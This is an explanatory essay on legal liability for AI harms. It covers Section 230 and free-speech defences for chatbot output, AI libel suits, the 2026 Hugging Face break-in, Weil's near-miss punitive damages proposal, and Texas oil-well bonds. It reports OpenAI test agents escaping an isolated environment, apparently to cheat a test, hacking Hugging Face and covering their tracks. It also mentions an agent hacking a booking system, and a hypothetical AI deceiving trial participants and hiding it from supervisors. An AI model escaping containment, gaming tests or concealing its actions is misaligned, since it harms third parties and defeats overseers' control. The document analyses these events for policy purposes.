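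In free conversation there may be no source page. If a chatbot spends weeks encouraging a user's delusion, its developer cannot point to a third party who wrote the encouragement. The user's messages shaped the replies, but under the statute a company that is responsible "in part" for content is still a provider of the content. Developers seem to recognise that their position is weak here. Fortune (2025) reported that Character Technologies did not plead Section 230 against Garcia.

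### What courts have decided

The most direct ruling on generated text concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued Meta over a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap share and then sell their own holdings to the people they persuaded. Ads on Facebook and Instagram featured well-known business figures such as Kevin O'Leary of the TV show *Shark Tank*. The investors, who put their losses at more than $300 million, alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the ads' text and images.

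On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal district court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* reproduces his reasoning. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompts, but that the language was "still the creation of Meta". This largely rejects the argument that a model merely carries out a user's request. However, he was assuming that the investors' account was true, and Meta could still have disputed at trial how much its tools contributed.

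The same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent ads that used their likenesses. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had chosen the unlawful content and Meta's tools for distributing it were neutral. Across the two rulings, he distinguished writing an ad from distributing it.

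But on 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over false statements in the sale of securities. To defeat Section 230, the investors had said that Meta helped to create the ads. Meta argued that, if so, the suit was about its own false statements and the 1998 statute applied. Seeborg agreed, and in July another judge in the same district followed his ruling in two similar cases. A developer in Meta's position may therefore lose the Section 230 argument and still pay no damages.

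Libel suits against chatbot developers have so far depended on issues other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Walters lost for three separate reasons. The journalist had not believed the statement, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted suffering no actual damage.

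The court's discussion of fault matters most for incentives. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a model it knew would invent facts. The court replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he offered none. A claimant with such evidence might still win, but the blog notes that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

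The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. *Walters* does not establish that such warnings are always enough, since the reader in that case had seen ChatGPT invent things before and established within 90 minutes that it had done so again. If warnings were always enough, a developer could replace an expensive precaution with a disclaimer.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, has a stronger case against Google. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the cited pages contained the claim. It says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, and it claims total damages of $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026)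 points out that, unlike the claimants in some earlier cases, Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No court has ruled on whether Google is liable.

On 24 July, a Delaware trial judge refused to dismiss another libel suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's models kept inventing crimes and attributing them to him after he had complained repeatedly. Google sought dismissal on the issues of publication, fault and damages. It did not rely on Section 230, and it accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. The judge stressed that Delaware requires little of a claimant at this stage.

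As of late November 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model generates. The closest decision, the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), concerns social media. The court held on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A trial judge can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the outset, but a company that loses its motion to dismiss must generally wait until the case ends to appeal.

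Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects to the ruling because the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. His concern is reasonable, since a small company can go bankrupt defending a case it would win. The ruling means that a developer has to pay legal fees even when it has a good defence. Those fees give it some reason to take precautions against being sued, but they bear little relation to the size of the harm.

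### Whether output is speech, and whose

If Section 230 is a poor fit for generated text, the First Amendment becomes the more important defence. The two defences are in tension, because a developer using Section 230 argues that somebody else provided the words, but to claim its own right to free speech it has to argue that the words express its choices. Miers's view that chatbots convey their developers' editorial framing weakens the Section 230 argument and strengthens the First Amendment one.

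The company's claim relies on cases about editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that social media companies exercise protected judgment when they select and arrange posts. A developer that trains a model to be polite, or to stay neutral about elections, also makes choices about expression. But in a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a human is still making the choice when an AI system determines what counts as hateful. The same doubt applies to a chatbot reply that no one at the company foresaw or wanted.

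A user also has a First Amendment claim, at least when she directs the model to help her write something of her own. Readers and listeners have a broader claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that obstructed the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad, relying on the rights of the Americans who wanted to receive it. On that reasoning, a chatbot's answer could be protected even if the software has no rights or intentions.

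Character Technologies and Google made this argument in *Garcia*. In her order of May 2025, Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had compared it to films and video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She left the question open, although her ruling is often reported as a finding that chatbot output is not speech. The case settled before she had to decide.

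The free-speech case for protecting chatbot output is strongest when a user has asked for information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that its publisher had no duty to check them, because liability would deter publishers from spreading ideas. Someone who asks ChatGPT about mushrooms, drug doses or the case for assisted dying wants the same thing as a library user, and to that person the text is no different from a human author's.

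There is also an economic reason for protection, which is that an accurate answer can be worth far more to its reader, and to the people she passes it on to, than the developer earns from it. A developer that pays for all the harm from its answers but collects little of the benefit will answer too few questions. Faced with a large verdict over one reply about medication, it may refuse to discuss medication at all. The people who lose good advice as a result have no legal claim against anyone, so the developer doesn't bear their losses. Schwartzstein and Shleifer make this argument about activities worth more to society than to the firm, and it applies to speech more naturally than to most industries.

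A developer generally trains one model for the whole country, so a jury in one state, or an attorney general seeking re-election, could influence what everyone can read. Brown, who opposes a 2023 proposal by two senators to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether, adds that smaller companies would be the first to decide that the legal risk is too great.

These arguments are strong against liability for ideas and accurate information. They are weaker for invented facts about a named person, which readers have no interest in receiving. *Winter* also protected a publisher that had not written the book, while a chatbot's developer is closer to being the author. The First Amendment has never protected all speech, and fraud is one exception. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after the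 publisher conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help criminals.

In libel cases, the First Amendment usually raises the standard of fault without barring the claim. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ordinary carelessness is therefore not enough to make a defendant liable to a public figure. In *Walters*, OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were enough to defeat the allegation of malice, so the court did not need to ask whether a further $50 million of testing would have been worth the money.

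### Content and design

Claimants try to avoid both defences by challenging a product's design instead of its content. This approach succeeded in the California trial over social media addiction. Meta and YouTube asked the judge to set aside the verdict, arguing that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the claim. In her June 2026 order, which Mondaq quotes, she cited the evidence of harm from design alone and noted that she had repeatedly told the jury not to base liability on activities that Section 230 protects. She considered that *Moody* dealt with editorial decisions and did not settle whether the First Amendment bars liability for harmful design.

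The damages, including those from a similar verdict in New Mexico, total more than $381 million, according to *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield* (Jones, 2026). Higher courts may still reject the distinction between content and design.

The distinction is harder to draw for chatbots. On Instagram, users supply the posts and Meta supplies the endless feed, so a jury can at least try to imagine the same feed with different posts. With ChatGPT, OpenAI's model supplies the words, and most of its harmful traits reach the user through them. A useful test is whether a jury could find the product defective without judging any message. A jury could do this if the fault was a missing age check, as in *Garcia*, but not if it was a reply that explains how to make a weapon, even if the claimant calls the fault a lack of safeguards. A jury would have to read many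 messages to find a tendency to flatter, but it would not have to condemn the opinion in any of them.

OpenAI is testing the limits of these defences in the suits over the shooting at Florida State University. It argues that the law does not make chatbots liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack replies that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

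### The effect on precautions

A defence reduces the incentive to take care even when nobody knows whether it will succeed. Suppose the $10 billion harm in the running example came from a model's answers, and the developer could pay for all of it. If the developer thinks a speech defence has a 60% chance of success, the collectable share is 40%. Under strict liability, the developer would not take the $50 million precaution, because the share must be at least 50% for the precaution to be worthwhile. Under negligence, where the threshold is 25%, it still would. If the chance of success were 80%, the share would fall to 20% and the developer would not take the precaution under either rule.

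Developers are least likely to pay for injuries to strangers that result from accurate information. A criminal who learns from a chatbot how to carry out an attack may do enormous harm to people who never used it, and the developer can argue that the information was true and that it did not intend to help him. If courts require intent, as *Rice* may suggest, a developer that was merely careless would owe nothing. Developers may also escape liability for false claims about vaccines or elections, which often defame nobody and cause losses too scattered for anyone to sue over. Section 230 would also protect them from liability for harm caused by pages that a chatbot quotes exactly.

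The defences also affect which precautions a developer chooses. If liability attaches to design but not to content, age checks and parental alerts will save more in expected damages than better answers to dangerous questions, even where better answers would prevent more harm. Legal advice can also discourage safer answers. Crowell & Moring tell platforms that want to preserve a Section 230 defence to avoid prompts and default settings that steer a generative tool's output according to its content. Making a tool refuse to help with a bomb is steering of this kind. The conflict between safety and preserving the defence is smaller for companies that use AI only to remove harmful posts, because Section 230 separately protects good-faith moderation, and a California federal court held in 2024 that moderating with AI does not forfeit the statute's protection.

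Neither defence fits an AI agent that, acting on its own, breaks into a company's servers and deletes its records. Section 230 has little to apply to, because the company's complaint is about the intrusion and does not need to treat the developer as a publisher. The First Amendment is a poor fit because a law against breaking into computers punishes the entry. The agent's commands are text, but they do damage whether or not anyone reads or believes them. An agent that publishes a libel raises the same questions as a chatbot. One that sends fraudulent emails also causes harm through words, but the First Amendment does not protect those words.

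For intrusions, then, the argument moves to who is responsible for the agent's acts. The Ninth Circuit touched on this in an August 2026 ruling under the federal hacking statute. Masnick (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit* that the judges see a person, not the software, as gaining access to the computer. It is difficult to decide whether that person is the user who gave the instruction or someone at the company that built the agent.

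## The Hugging Face break-in and punitive damages for near misses

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking for a way to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* cites reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that the agents tried to cover their tracks. No customer had asked for the attack, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered it.

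The direct damage was small. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, says that, according to Hugging Face, the agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect its other models, applications or software packages. OpenAI nevertheless called the attack a "warning shot". Many companies build products from files they download from Hugging Face, so agents that had tampered with those files could have done harm far beyond one company. It is unclear how likely that was. But the attack showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents at once, and compensating Hugging Face for its losses would not make OpenAI pay for that risk.

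### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face's most natural claim would be negligence. Two years before the break-in, van der Merwe and colleagues thought existing law could plausibly make a developer liable for a hypothetical accident like this one, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face.

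Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, considers strict liability unlikely under current law. He says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts probably won't impose it on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Courts weigh an activity's social value when deciding whether it is abnormally dangerous, along with the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it and how common the activity is. OpenAI could also say that it was running a security test, which safety advocates want developers to do.

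A claimant would have to show that OpenAI was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the opacity of AI systems is less of an obstacle to proving fault than it seems. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she says, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A court might draw a similar inference when hundreds of agents leave an environment their developer had described as isolated.

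Even if Hugging Face won, it might not receive much. It could claim the cost of investigating the breach and securing its systems, and perhaps some lost business. But OpenAI could contest even these sums, because many courts refuse to compensate financial losses in negligence cases when the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue OpenAI and instead publicly asked it for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). The figure was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. He said that his company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, as reported in Playtech's Romanian article *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. This is a common problem with small claims against large companies, which may be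 good but worth less than they cost to pursue.

Suppose that Hugging Face could prove $5 million in losses (an invented figure), and that OpenAI had put the chance of such a break-in at 10% before the test. OpenAI's expected liability would have been $500,000. That might justify paying an engineer for a few months, but a company would not rebuild its testing environment to avoid it.

### Who accessed the computers

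The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, lets prosecutors bring charges and some victims sue. Its central provisions apply to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. When software accesses the computer, a court has to decide whose access it was and whether that person intended it.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who gains access to a computer when an AI agent logs in. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an agent that can log into a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and a trial judge ordered the company to comply. The appeals court overturned that order because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal Act or California's equivalent. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) quotes the court's description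 of the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The customer was therefore the one who gained access to Amazon's computers.

The court relied heavily on how Comet works. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the agent sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions back, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because a broader reading could have made ordinary shoppers criminals. They limited the decision to the facts before them and left Amazon free to sue for breach of contract or in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling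 in place on 10 September.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, with no customer involved. If an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user.

But treating the agent as a tool makes intent harder to prove. A tool has no intentions in law, and the people running the test seem to have intended the agents to stay inside it. A claimant would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or perhaps knew they were doing so and let them continue. Leaving a test environment badly secured is careless, but it doesn't amount to intending a break-in. The Act also expressly rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software.

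Perhaps nobody meets the intent requirement. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, an American court might say that the user accessed the system. But he had only asked for a place in the class, and the developer may have intended even less.

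### What followed the break-in

California courts will hear two suits that rely partly on state law. Those courts do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of a state statute, so *Perplexity* may carry less weight there.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The agents had not attacked LASST, but the group says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about what happened. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

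California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state accuses the company of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing, and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or many people. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from misconduct, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

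IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks on outsiders. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of the 700 agents at Hugging Face, they would total $3.5 million. OpenAI might have to give up more than that in profits, but the profit from a test is hard to determine. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its agents could matter more than the money, and it would work like regulation.

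Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and attorneys general from more than a dozen states have asked the company to preserve documents. Members of a Senate subcommittee sent Altman questions in September (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). As of late November 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to have sued or announced a settlement, and no prosecutor appears to have brought charges.

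OpenAI changed its practices before any court required it to. It says it has introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and closer monitoring, and has notified the organisations affected. It also published technical and independent reports on the incident. In September Altman slowed OpenAI's AI development, and later that month the company paused the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. The delay probably cost OpenAI far more than Hugging Face could have won in court.

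A developer can therefore have strong reasons to respond to a near miss even when it expects to pay almost no damages, but those reasons depend on publicity. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out his company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If he is right, developers whose agents escaped without making the news have had less reason to spend money on the problem.

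### Charging catastrophic risk to near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay for the risk of *uninsurable harms* when a near miss occurs. An uninsurable harm is one too large, too correlated or too uncertain for insurers to cover, or one after which no court could award compensation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that ordinary damages cannot make a developer bear the risk of such a harm, because if it happens the developer will be bankrupt or the courts will no longer be working.

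Under his proposal, courts or legislatures would apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI. They would also allow punitive damages in near-miss cases, set according to the uninsurable risk the developer took. Punitive damages usually require that the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, but these cases would not.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant therefore also receives $20 million in punitive damages.

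Charging $2 billion in this one case makes the developer bear the whole risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it was merely possible, the award has to be larger. Let U be the expected uninsurable harm from a deployment, q the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful claim, and D the punitive award. The developer's expected payment is q × D. For that to equal U, the award must be

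D = U / q

If a deployment carries $500 million of expected uninsurable harm and a 10% chance of a near miss, the punitive award for a near miss must be $5 billion ($500 million divided by 10%). Shavell uses the same reasoning to argue for multiplying damages when wrongdoers often escape liability, except that here the developer escapes paying for the catastrophe because nobody could collect.

In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that the punitive award should also depend on how much measures to prevent the actual harm would reduce the catastrophic risk. Suppose the same deployment has a 5% chance of an agent escaping and a 20% chance of a privacy leak, and that preventing leaks reduces the catastrophic risk a quarter as much as preventing escapes. One way to apply Weil's principle is to charge the developer $5 billion for an escape and $1.25 billion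 for a leak. Each then adds $250 million to the developer's expected payments, which again total $500 million. If preventing leaks did not reduce the catastrophic risk at all, a leak would carry no punitive damages and an escape would cost $10 billion.

Punitive damages for near misses can have a large effect on precautions. Suppose that the $10 billion harm in the running example is uninsurable, so the developer would pay nothing if it happened, and that there is a 10% chance of a near miss. Without the precaution, expected harm is $200 million and a near miss costs the developer $2 billion. With it, expected harm is $100 million and a near miss costs $1 billion. The precaution costs $50 million and saves the developer $100 million in expected payments. Even a company with only $2 billion in assets would take it, although under strict liability with ordinary damages it saved that company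 only $20 million.

However, the developer must be able to pay the award. The table shows what happens to a developer with $2 billion as near misses become rarer, assuming expected uninsurable harm of $500 million.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 25% | $2 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $200 million |
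| 1% | $50 billion | $20 million |

Below 25%, the developer cannot pay the full award, which is the problem the proposal was designed to solve. The proposal works best for a rich company whose dangerous systems often fail in small ways.

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that an insurer's money would back the award. In the interview he estimates that the largest existing policies cover about $10 billion. He would initially set the line between insurable and uninsurable harm at the low end and raise it for any developer that could buy more cover. Ordinary damages would then deal with harm below the line.

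### The constitutional limit

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has interpreted this as a limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. It declined to set a fixed maximum but said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be valid. For $5 million in compensation, that guidance allows about $45 million in punitive damages.

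The award in the example is $5 billion, or 1,000 times the compensation. If a court cut it to $45 million, the developer would pay a total of $50 million after a near miss. With a 10% chance of that happening, its expected payment would be $5 million, or 1% of the $500 million risk. The punitive damages in Weil's clinical trial would also exceed this guidance, since they are 200 times the compensation.

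Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples, but notes that some precedents support them. The most helpful is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on a loss of only $19,000. The main opinion took into account the much greater harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused had it succeeded. Weil's argument about near misses is similar.

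But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes it difficult to extend that argument to catastrophes, and is arguably a bigger obstacle than the ratio. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm that counts is harm to the claimant. Hugging Face could ask a jury to consider what else the agents might have done to it, but could not easily ask for damages based on what they might have done to everyone else, who would bear nearly all of the risk in a catastrophe.

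A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the limit on punitive damages that the Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution. A legislature might do better to turn the award into a civil penalty payable to the state. The ban on excessive fines would then apply, and a court would have to decide whether a penalty based on a catastrophe that never happened was out of proportion to the offence.

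### Four objections

Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the probabilities. In Weil's own example, an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% would support an award of $200 million, while one who puts it at 2% would support $20 billion. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem and expects each side to bring its own experts. He thinks juries' estimates can be imprecise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay on average. He adds that a jury sees how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to judge the risk in advance.

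Unbiased jury mistakes average out only for a developer that can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $3 billion. A developer with $2 billion pays either $1 billion or everything it has, so it expects to pay $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion, which weakens its incentive to take care.

Weil also goes too far in claiming that liability demands less knowledge than regulation. He says that a regulator must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. But a regulator considering a $50 million precaution needs to know only whether it prevents more than $50 million of expected harm. A jury has to set a dollar amount, and a tenfold error in its estimate of the risk means a tenfold error in the award.

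The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula under which punitive damages would rise with the number of danger signs present from a set list. Weil replies that Hanson's formula is fairly arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgment. He would welcome a better formula and notes that a legislature could make juries follow one. A fixed formula would at least let a developer work out its liability before deployment.

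Punitive damages might also lead developers to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose that a filter halves the chance of a near miss, from 10% to 5%, but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If the award stays at $5 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $500 million to $250 million, so it would spend up to $250 million on the filter. Courts could remove this saving by raising the award to $10 billion, but they would need good information about how often near misses happen, and the developer would have to be able to pay that much.

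This is why Weil wants the award to depend on whether preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. He concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little about catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. A developer could also hide near misses, which would save it billions under his proposal. According to California's complaint, OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, and Weil's proposal would probably need such a requirement.

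A catastrophe might also come without warning. Weil agrees that his proposal does not work well if developers expect near misses to be rare. OpenAI's 80 incidents suggest that developers lose control of agents fairly often at present, so this kind of danger does produce warnings, but other kinds may not. If a system behaved well until it had the opportunity to do great damage, courts would have no smaller case to judge first, and a terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon might succeed on the first attempt. Compulsory insurance could help here, because the developer would pay premiums whether or not a near miss occurred, but an insurer would still have to be willing to cover the risk.

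Finally, judges may refuse to adopt the proposal. Weil argues that state courts can relax the rule requiring malice or recklessness, and that doing so would suit the deterrent purpose of punitive damages. But he mainly wants legislatures to make the change, because a judge can decide only the case at hand, perhaps years after the accident, whereas legislators can set out in advance what developers will owe. No American court appears to have awarded punitive damages for the unrealised risk of an AI catastrophe.

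### Whether tort law should be central

Weil was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who argued in May 2024 that tort law should play an important but subsidiary role in governing frontier AI. They think it can fill the gap until the United States has proper regulation and support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Weil thinks liability should come first because it makes developers internalise the risks they create.

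They disagree partly about who is likely to find new precautions. Weil thinks regulators can make companies adopt established safety practices, but that no regulator could write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe, because nobody knows how. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for new solutions. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability encourages firms to do more than the rules require. They also think courts can adapt faster than regulators in some respects, and that companies may find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency.

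But they doubt that developers will judge their own risks well. If liability is the main restraint, the companies most eager to go ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. A company that believes its model is safe expects to pay nothing, however large the damages would be. Weil's answer is again compulsory insurance, because the developer would then need a more cautious company, the insurer, to agree with its estimate. This is reasonable, but it means that lawsuits alone are not enough, and Weil himself calls the arrangement a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation.

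Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could discourage work that benefits society more than it harms it. Weil would instead subsidise valuable kinds of AI development directly. He sees no reason to subsidise developers indirectly by letting them ignore the risks they create, especially when they could reduce those risks without losing much of the benefit.

On other points the two sides are close. Both want legislation to improve on existing tort law, and van der Merwe and colleagues say legislators could change the rules on damages above compensation. They are also wary of liability shields, and Weil wants any new regulatory statute to say that it does not displace tort claims. Weil accepts that liability does not solve the problem of enforcing judgments across borders, and that a developer may be unable to defend its models against a foreign government's hackers however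 much it would have to pay in damages.

Van der Merwe and colleagues' view fits the Hugging Face case better as an account of existing law. The victim did not sue, and the most serious legal threat to OpenAI came from a state that wants a court to order the company to change its conduct. A rule requiring secure test environments would have applied before the attack, whether or not anyone could later prove a loss. The case is weaker evidence about the law that Weil wants. If Hugging Face had stood to win $5 billion, it would probably have found the time and resources to sue, and OpenAI would have had a financial reason to secure the test, provided it had known about the liability in advance. So far no legislature has given developers that warning.

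## Texas oil wells and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In theory, a firm takes too little care if bankruptcy would spare it part of the cost of an accident. The best evidence that firms behave this way comes from Texas, where thousands of small oil and gas companies could cause damage they could not afford to clean up. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal ("plug") it, because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Around the year 2000, two-fifths of Texas operators took in less than $87,000 a year. Many would have struggled to plug even one or two wells, and those that went bankrupt could leave "orphan" wells for the state to deal with.

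### The bond requirement

In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every operator post a bond, replacing a weaker rule from 1991. Under a bond, an insurer promises to pay for cleanup, up to a fixed amount, if the operator does not. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects.

Operators needed a bond when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, assigned the renewal months, so a firm could not delay the bond by choosing a later date. Boomhower could therefore compare output between firms that already had bonds and firms that did not yet need them. For other outcomes he compared the periods before and after the change, and he checked the results against Louisiana.

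About 10% of operators left the industry in a normal year, and the bond requirement raised that figure by roughly five to seven percentage points. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the effect for each fifth of the industry.

| Size of operator | Usual yearly exit rate | Extra exits in the year of the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 20.8% | 9.8 points |
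| Second fifth | 15.8% | 10.9 points |
| Middle fifth | 9.0% | 5.4 points |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3% | 3.6 points |
| Largest fifth | 4.3% | 1.4 points |

The estimate for the largest firms is too small to distinguish from zero. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their production by about 5% once they had bonds. No similar drop followed licence renewals in other years. Most of this production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The rest was expensive and may have done more harm than good.

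Pollution also fell. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms and did not change meaningfully among the largest. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison. The blowout figures are the weakest evidence because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms.

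He measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm needed a bond until nine months later. This timing makes it harder to rule out other causes, but the law could plausibly have affected firms before they needed bonds. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, says that insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record. A firm that expected to need a bond soon therefore had a reason to improve its record at once.

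Part of the improvement came because the small drillers with the worst records closed. A bond requirement can also drive out firms worth keeping, because insurers charge for assessing each firm as well as for the losses they expect. In Texas this drawback seems to have been modest compared with the fall in pollution.

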